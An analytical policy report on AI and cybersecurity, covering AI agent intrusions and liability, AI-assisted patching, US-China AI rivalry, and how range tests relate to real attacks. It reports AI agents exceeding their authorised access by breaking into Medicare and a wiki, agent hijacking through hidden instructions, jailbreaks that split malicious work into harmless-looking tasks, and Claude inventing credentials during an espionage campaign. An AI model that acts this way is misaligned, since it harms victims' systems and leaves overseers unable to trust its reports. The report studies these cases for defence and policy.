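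On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily mistake it for an attack by the NSA. A quick message explaining that a test had gone wrong might prevent retaliation, provided Beijing believed it. Washington would also have to know about the intrusion, which depends on how quickly developers notice and report it.

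### Does computer-crime law fit?

Computer-crime laws generally require a guilty mind. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 requires that the intruder meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. An agent isn't a person, so a court can't convict it. OpenAI's staff had apparently asked for research, not a break-in, and the company didn't learn of the Medicare intrusion for weeks. On the facts made public, it's hard to identify anyone who had the required intent when the intrusion took place.

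HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has tested this. The Australian Federal Police said only that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. Information Age reports that several Australian experts had called for a prosecution, and that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because the law didn't cover what happened.

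A developer's repeated carelessness might not change the answer. A company that has watched its agents break out of one test knows the next test is risky, but that isn't the same as intending to enter a particular computer. For some American offences, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the access itself must still be intentional. Victims could sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent, though a victim with little measurable loss, such as Medicare, would have little to claim.

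The Australian review suggested closing this gap with a "failure to prevent" offence. A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would be liable if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Similarly, under Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, a company can be guilty when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Bribery still involves a human offender, but harm by an AI agent may not, so the Australian offence would have to be defined by the harm and by what the company did to prevent it.

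In a case like the Medicare one, prosecutors would ask what access the company gave the agent, whether anyone monitored it, and why the company took at least six weeks to notice. The American practices could serve as a standard for judging the company's conduct, even though they are voluntary and foreign.

The suggested wording needs revision. Read literally, it would also cover a criminal who talks a model into attacking a hospital, and the publisher of an open-weight model that someone else has altered. It would miss a business that deploys another company's agent with far too much access, because that business didn't develop the model. Legislators could fix that gap by extending the offence to whoever operates the agent, since the American definition of a control incident already covers operators.

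Criminal liability could also make developers less candid. Australia apparently learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it, and a company facing prosecution might keep quiet about an intrusion that nobody else had noticed. The Australian government seems aware of this risk, since companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. The protection would have to be generous enough to make reporting the safer choice, but not so generous that a report excuses months of neglect.

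## AI as a means of defence, and the case against restraint

Reporting rules mainly help future victims. Some American and British officials would rather use AI to fix security flaws before criminals or unsupervised agents can exploit them. They think the greater danger is that a hospital or water company will have no capable model when its attackers do. If they are right, any measure that keeps strong models scarce also leaves flaws unfixed, and governments should make those models widely available instead of holding them back.

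In the purpose clause of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump accepts that advanced AI raises new security concerns, but he refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and wants the best technology "deployed rapidly" against threats. In a White House announcement six weeks later (2026), Pentagon head Pete Hegseth spoke of a "wartime footing" to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities". Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's NCSC, said in June that officials were using frontier models to identify flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find.

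### Why the owner should find the flaw first

If the software that runs a hospital's gateway has had a flaw for ten years, a model that can find it for a criminal can also find it for the software's maker. The maker has the source code, which the criminal may not have, and can test an attack on its own copy without setting off alarms. It can also issue a patch. The hospital has the logs, which may show whether somebody has already used the flaw. Once the hospital installs the patch, attackers can no longer use the flaw against it, even with a much better model.

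Old software contains a large but limited stock of such flaws. Defenders who search early can shrink that stock before attackers with similar models start looking. If a government delays a model for everyone, the flaws stay where they are. If it delays only the models that law-abiding organisations use, criminals with open-weight models get to search alone. On 27 August more than 100 technology and security companies warned in an open letter of a "narrowing window" for defenders to act, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026). (Many of them sell the tools they want defenders to have, OpenAI among them.)

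Microsoft provides the best evidence that owners can find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. In October it fixed more than 1,400 in one monthly batch, compared with the usual 100 or so, and credited AI for most of the increase. Attackers were known to be exploiting only one of them, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), though they may have been exploiting others undetected.

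OpenAI's work on Linux is a more mixed example, because it could help attackers as well as defenders. That month it ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and found 2,300 candidate bugs. Hackaday reports that the system turned 948 of them into working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine, at a cost of about $1.2 million. OpenAI is reporting the bugs to the kernel's developers and submitting patches. A criminal with the same model could have used those 948 exploits to take over machines they had already got into. The argument for spreading AI therefore depends on defenders having the model at least as early as attackers and patching the bugs they find, which usually takes longer than finding them.

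New code also brings new flaws, so there are always more to find. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that an expert consultation by the US National Academies expected AI to raise cyber risk in the near term but to improve security in the long run, given investment and coordination. That forecast is more cautious than the one in the president's order.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

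The American government began testing AI as a means of defence before the current generation of models. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs and supplied a way to build and test each program. Teams scored more for patching a flaw than for finding one, and a patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the program.

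In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. By DARPA's count, they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

The result showed that a machine could both find and repair software flaws for less than the cost of a few hours of a consultant's time. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the contestants didn't have to persuade anyone to install their patches. Older systems in everyday use, such as a hospital's fifteen-year-old records system, also rarely come with a well-organised test setup.

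### Britain scans its own code

In 2026 the British government ran a trial closer to real conditions. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which specialists from nine public organisations, helped by AISI and the NCSC, used frontier models to search the government's published source code. The centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, gave the teams access to the models and let them build their own tools.

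One team passed each program through six AI stages, each of which challenged the findings of the one before. In one case the system downgraded a finding after it found a backup mechanism. A team member then checked every line by hand. Another team ran conventional scanners first, gave the model their output as leads, and had it look for ways to combine several small weaknesses into one attack.

The teams produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. One of the most serious concerned a repository behind an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially worded comment on a proposed code change, and an automated process would run part of the comment as a command. An attacker could have used this to steal the process's access keys, and perhaps to approve their own changes. The organisations fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone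 had exploited them.

The price is impressively low but excludes staff time, which probably cost more. The 407 findings include weaknesses that departments already knew about and had guarded against, so fewer than 407 were new. Because the code was public, attackers could have run the same search. The government's advantage was that it knew how its services fitted together and could repair them. The second phase extends to private code, which outsiders will find harder to search.

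The centre found that many models at or near the frontier do about equally well at scanning code if people organise the work properly. Defenders may therefore lose less than they fear when a government holds back the best model. But attackers can also use the next-best models, so holding back the best one gives less protection.

The government also runs a service that monitors public bodies' systems for weaknesses and alerts the owners. The government says the time to fix a weakness has fallen from 50 days to eight. Much of that gain could come from telling the right person and following up, which doesn't require a frontier model.

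### Section 2 of the American order

Section 2 of Order 14409 deals with getting AI to defenders, and most of its deadlines were 30 days, half the time allowed for the review of new models under Section 3. The Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritize defending their own networks. CISA had to do the same for civilian agencies, and issued its three-day patching directive eight days after the order.

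The order also required CISA to expand federal services that use AI in defence, and to improve access to security tools for agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate", so a rural hospital could in principle use a model that the NSA considers dangerous enough to review. The budget office had to check whether existing grants could pay for AI that detects vulnerabilities, and the government's personnel office had to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

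NSPM-11, the memorandum that Trump signed later that week, extends this push for wider access to the military and intelligence agencies.

### Gold Eagle

The most ambitious part of section 2 is a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which the White House announced on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It is meant to stop duplicate reports. If a hundred banks use the same model to scan the same open-source program, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and a volunteer who maintains the program will get up to a hundred reports of each one. A senior official said that engineers from industry and government would then rank the flaws reported to the clearinghouse and fix them (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

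The White House's Gold Eagle initiative receives vulnerability reports through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Software there removes duplicates, ranks the reports and passes them to the university's CERT Coordination Center, which can contact the makers of the affected programs, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make one, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

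The Treasury leads the work with CISA and the Pentagon. This makes some sense, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already brought their leaders together with those of the AI developers. But the Treasury's role may discourage banks from taking part, because one of the main bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is a bureau of the Treasury. A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems is therefore telling the department that supervises it. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* raises the question of who gets access to the data and what they may use it for.

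Specialists disagree about whether the country needs Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have each started a coordination project. Stamos thinks that if the government wants a role, it should rebuild CISA, the agency Congress gave the task to. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security sees value in a body that checks reports before they reach maintainers, but says the coordination centre has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months.

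The strongest reason for the government to have a role is its knowledge of attackers. A software company can judge how severe a flaw is, but an intelligence agency may know which flaws a hostile intelligence service is trying to use against power stations. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, therefore thinks it is most useful to tell operators about a flaw and what they can do about it. A small utility without a security team needs that advice much more than another list of 1,400 bugs.

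It's hard to judge what Gold Eagle has achieved. At launch the White House said it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, and in August CISA described how it would sort them. The government does not appear to have published a count of the flaws it has fixed since then. In August, Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

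### Who pays, and who qualifies?

Order 14409 provided no new money, so developers have filled much of the gap. On 3 September OpenAI promised $1 billion of access to its Daybreak models for water and electricity companies, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that the pledge is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The credit presumably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion to provide, since OpenAI sets the price.

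A utility that rebuilds its security work around Daybreak could face a large bill in the seventh month. ICBA, the American community banks' association, has arranged subsidised access for eligible members and says it will look for "sustainable, cost-effective approaches" with OpenAI. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that Congress pay for work in the most vulnerable sectors, which would be a more dependable solution. *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the White House started Project Lifeline 250 in October, which offers free help, with support from industry, to hospitals in one state, South Carolina.

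Access has also gone first to organisations that were already well defended. Defense One (2026) reports that CISA was not in the first group to receive Mythos Preview in April and was still waiting in June. In May, security officials from more than a dozen states wrote to four AI companies asking to join their testing projects, according to Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026). Anthropic then offered states $100,000 in credits to try Mythos, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). The company limited the group to 100 members, though the United States has roughly 90,000 local governments.

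Developers have a reason to be selective about who can use their powerful models. The towns that most need such a model are often the least able to protect their accounts, and a criminal who steals a password can use the model too. Axios found that in some places the person in charge of IT may also be the school nurse, who can't be expected to run a frontier model or judge its findings.

Using the model to protect such places would probably be safer than giving them direct access to it. OpenAI's partners have built its cyber models into more than 35 products and services, so a security firm can run the model for many small clients. OpenAI is also training a first group of public-sector defenders with MS-ISAC, an organisation that already shares threat information with thousands of public bodies. If this works, far fewer people will need direct access than need protection, which would remove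 much of the apparent conflict between spreading AI and restricting it.

### What if someone steals the list?

A clearinghouse has to hold details of unfixed flaws. Moussouris calls it a "juicy target", because a thief could steal from one place what would otherwise take more than a thousand separate break-ins. At launch, the administration did not explain how it would protect the data.

A stolen clearinghouse database could cause hundreds of programs at once the kind of trouble that small leaks caused PHP and the Linux kernel in October. Details of a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, came out a day early. A researcher published a reconstruction before the patch existed, and attempts to exploit the flaw began before most administrators knew about it, according to Hackaday. In the Linux case, somebody sent a batch of kernel bugs to a public mailing list instead of the private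 one.

The Treasury's own security record is not reassuring. On 24 November its financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, disclosed that an intruder had got into some of its systems. IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026) reports that the bureau had not confirmed any theft. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports recent breaches at the CIA and FBI as well. No public evidence connects any of these breaches to Gold Eagle, whose reports go to Carnegie Mellon, not FinCEN.

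Supporters can point out that VINCE held unpatched flaws before Gold Eagle existed, and that large software makers keep lists of them too. Most researchers will also keep reporting directly to the makers, so the clearinghouse will hold only a fraction of the total. That makes it a smaller target but also less useful.

AI may reduce the value of a list of flaws stolen from the clearinghouse. If a search like OpenAI's costs $1.2 million, a hostile state with a comparable model could find the Linux flaws again without the list. But the search would take weeks, and the state might not have a comparable model. It would also lack the clearinghouse's ranking of which flaws matter most to American infrastructure. The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by deleting technical details as soon as a patch is out and keeping the ranking apart from the exploits.

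## AI from rival states as the threat

American officials who worry about a hostile state's AI most often mean China, and Chinese officials have similar worries about the United States. NIST's AI centre has called Chinese models insecure, and a Chinese minister has named two American models as a danger to China's infrastructure. Officials who see the threat this way consider who made a model before they consider what it can do.

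### Three different complaints

Suppose a hospital in Ohio books appointments with an agent that runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An official who objects to this might mean any of three things:

- **Foreign AI is insecure to use.** An outsider could trick the agent into handing over patients' details, or the software could send data somewhere it shouldn't.
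- **The foreign state will attack with AI.** Chinese intelligence could use a model to break into the hospital.
- **Dependence is a weakness in itself.** If the hospital can't work without Qwen, Alibaba or the Chinese government has a hold over it.

Attacks by a rival state, dependence on its suppliers and security flaws in its models can each occur without the others. Chinese spies can still attack a hospital that switches from a Chinese model to an American one. A flawless model can leave its users dependent on the supplier, and a model can be badly insecure even if its makers intend no harm. A Chinese official could make the same complaints about a company in Chengdu that writes its software with an American tool.

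### The American tests of DeepSeek

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. In September that year, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and other agencies.

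The most important result for a hospital is about *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants hidden instructions where an agent will read them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the centre's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. When the centre used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

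The hijacking result is good evidence that these models were riskier to use, but a buyer can't tell from the ratio how often an agent fails. The ratio would be the same if American agents followed 1% of hidden instructions and DeepSeek agents 12%, or if the figures were 5% and 60%. A company that downloads an open-weight model can also add its own filters, so the finished product may be safer than the model inside it.

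The jailbreak result probably matters less, though it looks more dramatic. A jailbroken model mainly harms the people its user attacks, not a hospital that runs the model for its own purposes. A determined criminal can also strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

The comparison also can't show that a model's nationality is the problem. The centre tested models from one Chinese developer and two American ones, and none from other countries. DeepSeek may have put less work into safeguards than OpenAI and Anthropic did. None of the published results is evidence that DeepSeek planted a weakness.

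Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but the centre had not measured dependence on foreign AI. The centre also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with cybersecurity. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so it would be useful for someone without that interest to repeat the tests.

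In 2025 American officials described Chinese models as poor and expensive. Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", and the centre found that one American model could match the best DeepSeek model for 35% less. By July 2026 the centre judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. American officials now worry instead that companies will choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough.

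### Keeping Chinese models out, or at least visible

The simplest response to an insecure model is to ban it, as Texas and New York did with DeepSeek on state government devices in early 2025. Federal practice has been less consistent. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

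The administration is considering a milder measure for private companies. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from 18 November 2026, describes a plan to make companies declare on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, would have to post such a notice. Officials hope to discourage the use of Chinese models without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. It isn't clear whether the idea has much support inside the administration.

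The plan is mainly a response to American companies' dependence on Chinese AI models. According to the same report, China hawks fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make these companies reliant on them, and in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. Two House committee chairmen have written to Airbnb, to the delivery company DoorDash and to Anysphere, which built a model for its coding tool Cursor on a version of the Chinese model Kimi.

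A notice on a website would be a crude guide to any of these risks, because it might look the same whether a company runs a downloaded copy of Qwen on its own servers in Virginia or sends its customers' messages to a server in China. Alibaba needn't receive any data from the downloaded copy and can't switch it off, so the company depends on Alibaba less than if it rented the model. After a dispute, the company would keep its copy but lose future versions, a loss that matters more the faster models improve.

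### Copying and computing power

American officials also accuse Chinese developers of building their models by copying American ones. The main method is *distillation*, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Unlike stealing a model's weights, this doesn't require a break-in, though it may violate the terms of service. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could impose sanctions on Chinese companies that did so, but it had not punished any by mid-November.

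According to ASPI's summary, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, had become common in Chinese industry and that Beijing encouraged it. Distillation matters for cybersecurity if the new model also acquires the original's hacking skill. The original developer's safeguards should limit this to some extent, since a model that refuses to write exploits produces none for the new model to train on. But the new model can still learn ordinary programming, which is much of what a hacker needs.

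On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department went further and extended its controls on AI chips to cover remote use. Previously, a Chinese company that couldn't import the best chips could rent them in a data centre abroad, such as in Indonesia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Because the department controls the chips rather than the remote session, it may avoid the legal doubts that surrounded its order to Anthropic.

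The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 of them would take around ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. But 760 chips are plenty to run a finished model. The rule should therefore slow the development of new Chinese models much more than it slows spies who already have a good model.

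The rules had effects within days. ASPI reports that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, cancelled a $150 million contract for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent's president said the rules "set everyone back in China". The rules may also make distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) more attractive, because it saves computing power.

### The Chinese minister's warning

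On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. He cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much faster to find vulnerabilities and develop malware, and said this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that Chen gave no example of an attack.

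Chen's description of the danger is close to the Five Eyes' warning in June. He says cybersecurity is entering a phase of "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI" (translated by Martin, 2026, in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He adds that some countries can already find flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks.

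Chen has reason to worry, because the NSA can get early access to models like Mythos, and a Chinese official could reasonably assume that it won't use them only for defence. But Chen doesn't mention China's own hacking. Martin points to leaked documents that appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. American warnings about Chinese hackers likewise tend to leave out the NSA's hacking.

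Cyber attack comes second on Chen's list of six risks. The first is political: "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours and undermine the Communist Party. Another is that countries with a lead in AI will impose technology controls, monopolise standards and build closed systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). This is the Chinese version of the worry about dependence. Chen's alternative is to treat AI as an "international public good", which fits Chinese developers' habit of publishing their models' parameters. (It also makes other countries more reliant on Chinese models.)

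Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded from the article that Beijing sees AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian task, Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports. The two governments still announced a channel for AI incidents less than two weeks later.

### China's rules and guidance

Other Chinese documents give rivals a much smaller role. One is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025), guidance written by a standards committee and the national cyber emergency centre, CNCERT, with help from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The first edition, a year earlier, warned that AI could automate cyberattacks by finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords and writing phishing emails. The second adds that open-source models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". *How China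 Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds the remedy for this open-source risk unsatisfying, because the framework proposes little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next.

The framework describes loss of control more vividly. It says that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It proposes safeguards including "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. These concerns apply equally to Chinese and American laboratories' agents. A new edition, released the day after Chen's article, makes loss of control a core risk and focuses on agents and robots.

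That same week, Chen's ministry published its own warning about AI agents. It said OpenAI's agents had reportedly taken over a German programmers' wiki between May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages there, including tips on evading restrictions. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reports that the ministry used the case to call for stronger safeguards.

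The Cybersecurity Law is binding, unlike the framework. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 commit the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and encourage the use of AI in cyber defence. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure who neglect their security duties rose tenfold, to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), for the gravest failures. The law used to hold foreigners responsible only for harming critical infrastructure, but it now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, and allows sanctions if the consequences are grave. It might therefore apply to an American developer whose agent strayed into a Chinese company's network, though an asset freeze would have little effect if the developer had no assets in China.

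Chinese agencies have also warned about particular products. In February and March 2026 they issued notices on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had become popular in China. CNCERT said its default settings were weak, some of its plugins were malicious, and hidden text in a web page could make it reveal system keys (summarised in Zhang, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity agency warns of risks in OpenClaw AI agent software*). NIST's centre found the last of these faults, called agent hijacking, in DeepSeek's models too. The agencies did not ban OpenClaw, and some local governments were subsidising its use at the time, according to TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use over potential security risks*.

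China's industry ministry gave a more pointed warning about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On 8 July it reported in its vulnerability database that the tool contained a "backdoor" that could send users' location and identity details to remote servers without their consent. *China advierte sobre riesgos del agente de IA Claude Code* (2026), on a Chinese state news site, lists the affected versions as 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. Anthropic doesn't offer its products in China, so the code may have been meant to detect unauthorised users, but it could still harm a Chinese company with secrets to protect. The ministry told users they could upgrade to a newer version without the code, so it was objecting to a particular fault and not to all American software.

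### Which measure answers which complaint

| Complaint | American response | Chinese response | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI is insecure to use | Tests of Chinese models, bars on some government devices | Product alerts, advice to uninstall or upgrade | Insecure products made at home |
| The foreign state will attack with AI | Limits on chips, threats of sanctions for copying | Higher fines for badly protected networks, wider reach over conduct abroad | Attackers who already have a capable model |
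| Dependence is a weakness | Disclosure of Chinese models, if adopted | State support for domestic AI | The higher cost of doing without foreign models |

Governments can easily pick the wrong measure if they treat the different risks from rival states' AI as one threat. Replacing Qwen, a Chinese model, won't keep Chinese intelligence out of a hospital whose network gateway is unpatched. Export controls on chips don't make a hijacked AI agent any safer, and a country that builds its own model may end up with a less secure one than it could have bought.

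Some complaints are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Intelligence agencies keep most of the evidence that a state is preparing attacks to themselves. But a laboratory in a third country could test Chinese and American agents with the same hidden instructions and count how many follow them, or install version 2.1.196 of Claude Code and record what it sends.

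## Do the tests foretell real attacks?

Two AI models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run. If such skill carries over to live networks, governments have a good reason to test models and limit access to them; otherwise, they could worry less about models and concentrate on passwords and patches. The evidence so far suggests that range results are a fairly good guide to what a frontier model can do once it can reach a network that nobody is monitoring, but a poor guide to how many organisations attackers will breach. Most of the AI-assisted breaches known from 2026 needed much less skill than AISI's hardest range.

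### From a solved range to a breached hospital

Suppose a criminal wants to use GPT-6.2 Astra against a hospital. He has to get the model to cooperate, and he needs a foothold, meaning some connection to the hospital's internal systems. The model then has to find a route to something valuable and finish before anyone stops it. The chance of a breach is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

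*P*(breach) = *P*(cooperation) × *P*(foothold) × *P*(route) × *P*(not stopped)

AISI's Zero Energy test measured only the third, on one network. If, with invented numbers, the third were 90% for the hospital and the others were 30%, 20% and 20%, the chance of a breach would be about 1%, despite the model's perfect record on the range.

Even a 1% chance of success could make attacks worthwhile for a criminal. At the median cost of $168 per run, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800, which a ransomware gang could recover from one victim. Once the criminal has a working jailbreak, he can also reuse it on the next hospital, which raises the chance for each later target to nearly 4%.

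Help Net Security lists the main differences between Zero Energy and a real attack. Most of them make the result overstate the risk to some organisations but not to others:

| Condition in the test | Overstates the risk from or to | Fair, or understates the risk from or to |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Users of the public version | Attackers with a jailbreak, stolen weights or a comparable open-weight model |
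| No security staff | Organisations that monitor their networks day and night | Organisations where nobody reads the alerts |
| Access to internal systems at the start | Attackers who begin outside | Insiders, and attackers who already have a foothold |
| Older patches, some Windows protections off | Networks that are fully up to date | Networks with even older software |
| Small network without cloud services | Companies that rely on a cloud provider's security | Companies with careless users and forgotten servers |
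| One narrow goal | Attacks that need further steps, such as sabotage | Criminals who will take anything valuable |
| Limited budget and no human guide | | Well-funded or skilled attackers |

The lack of security staff in the test is probably the best reason to discount the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so an attack of that length that began at 7 pm on a Friday would finish at about 10:25 the next morning. A hospital with staff watching its network overnight would have many chances to intervene, while one without them might not find out until Monday. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks such attacks would be detectable, but Diario TI reports that he warned detection only helps if defenders react in time. AISI also didn't test how well the models could avoid detection, so they may be stealthier than they looked.

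The test without safeguards exaggerates what an ordinary user can do with Astra today. But Haigh expects open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, to reach comparable skill during 2027, so the test may fairly indicate what a criminal could do with another model next year.

The router error gave the models a head start because they did not have to break into an outward-facing machine first. A real attacker would need another way in, but criminals already get that kind of access every day with phishing and stolen passwords.

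The administrator's credential that the models had to recover gives control of the research area's Windows machines. With that control, copying files or installing ransomware is fairly routine. Unlike the models, a real criminal can also try a thousand hospitals and continue only with those that prove vulnerable. No test on a single network can capture this advantage, and it may be the main way the result understates the danger.

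### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first well-documented case of spies handing most of an operation to an AI agent came before any of these range results. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a passage Schneier quotes in *AI as Cyberattacker*. The attackers got round the safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and posing as a security firm testing its clients.

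Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Fortune (2025) reports that at the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. But Claude sometimes invented login credentials or claimed to have extracted secrets that were in fact public. People therefore had to check its findings, and Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts doubted the 80–90% figure. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* cites Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, who found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often refuse or mislead everyone else. The figure also depends on what is being counted. In a conventional attack, an ordinary scanning program sends nearly all the requests but supplies a much smaller share of the skill. If people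 chose the targets and decided when to move on, their 10–20% of the work may have been the hard part. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish the technical traces that would have let other companies check its account.

Even on a sceptical reading, the campaign is a reason not to be reassured by low test scores. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly after it detected the campaign, so the attackers had presumably been using an older model. AISI put Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on cyber tasks at 16 minutes, which suggests that the attackers' model couldn't have got far alone, but it didn't have to, because skilled people were steering it. AISI itself calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" because models fail at some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard.

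Nobody knows how much difference the model made. A state-backed team might have broken into the same few organisations without it, only more slowly.

### What attackers did with AI in 2026

A year later there was much more evidence, most of it about ARTEX. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the group stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. In October the European Commission detected what its spokesman later called "an AI generated cyber campaign" and took several applications offline. He said the attackers had misused a publicly available tool but did not name it. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that Politico identified the tool as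 ARTEX.

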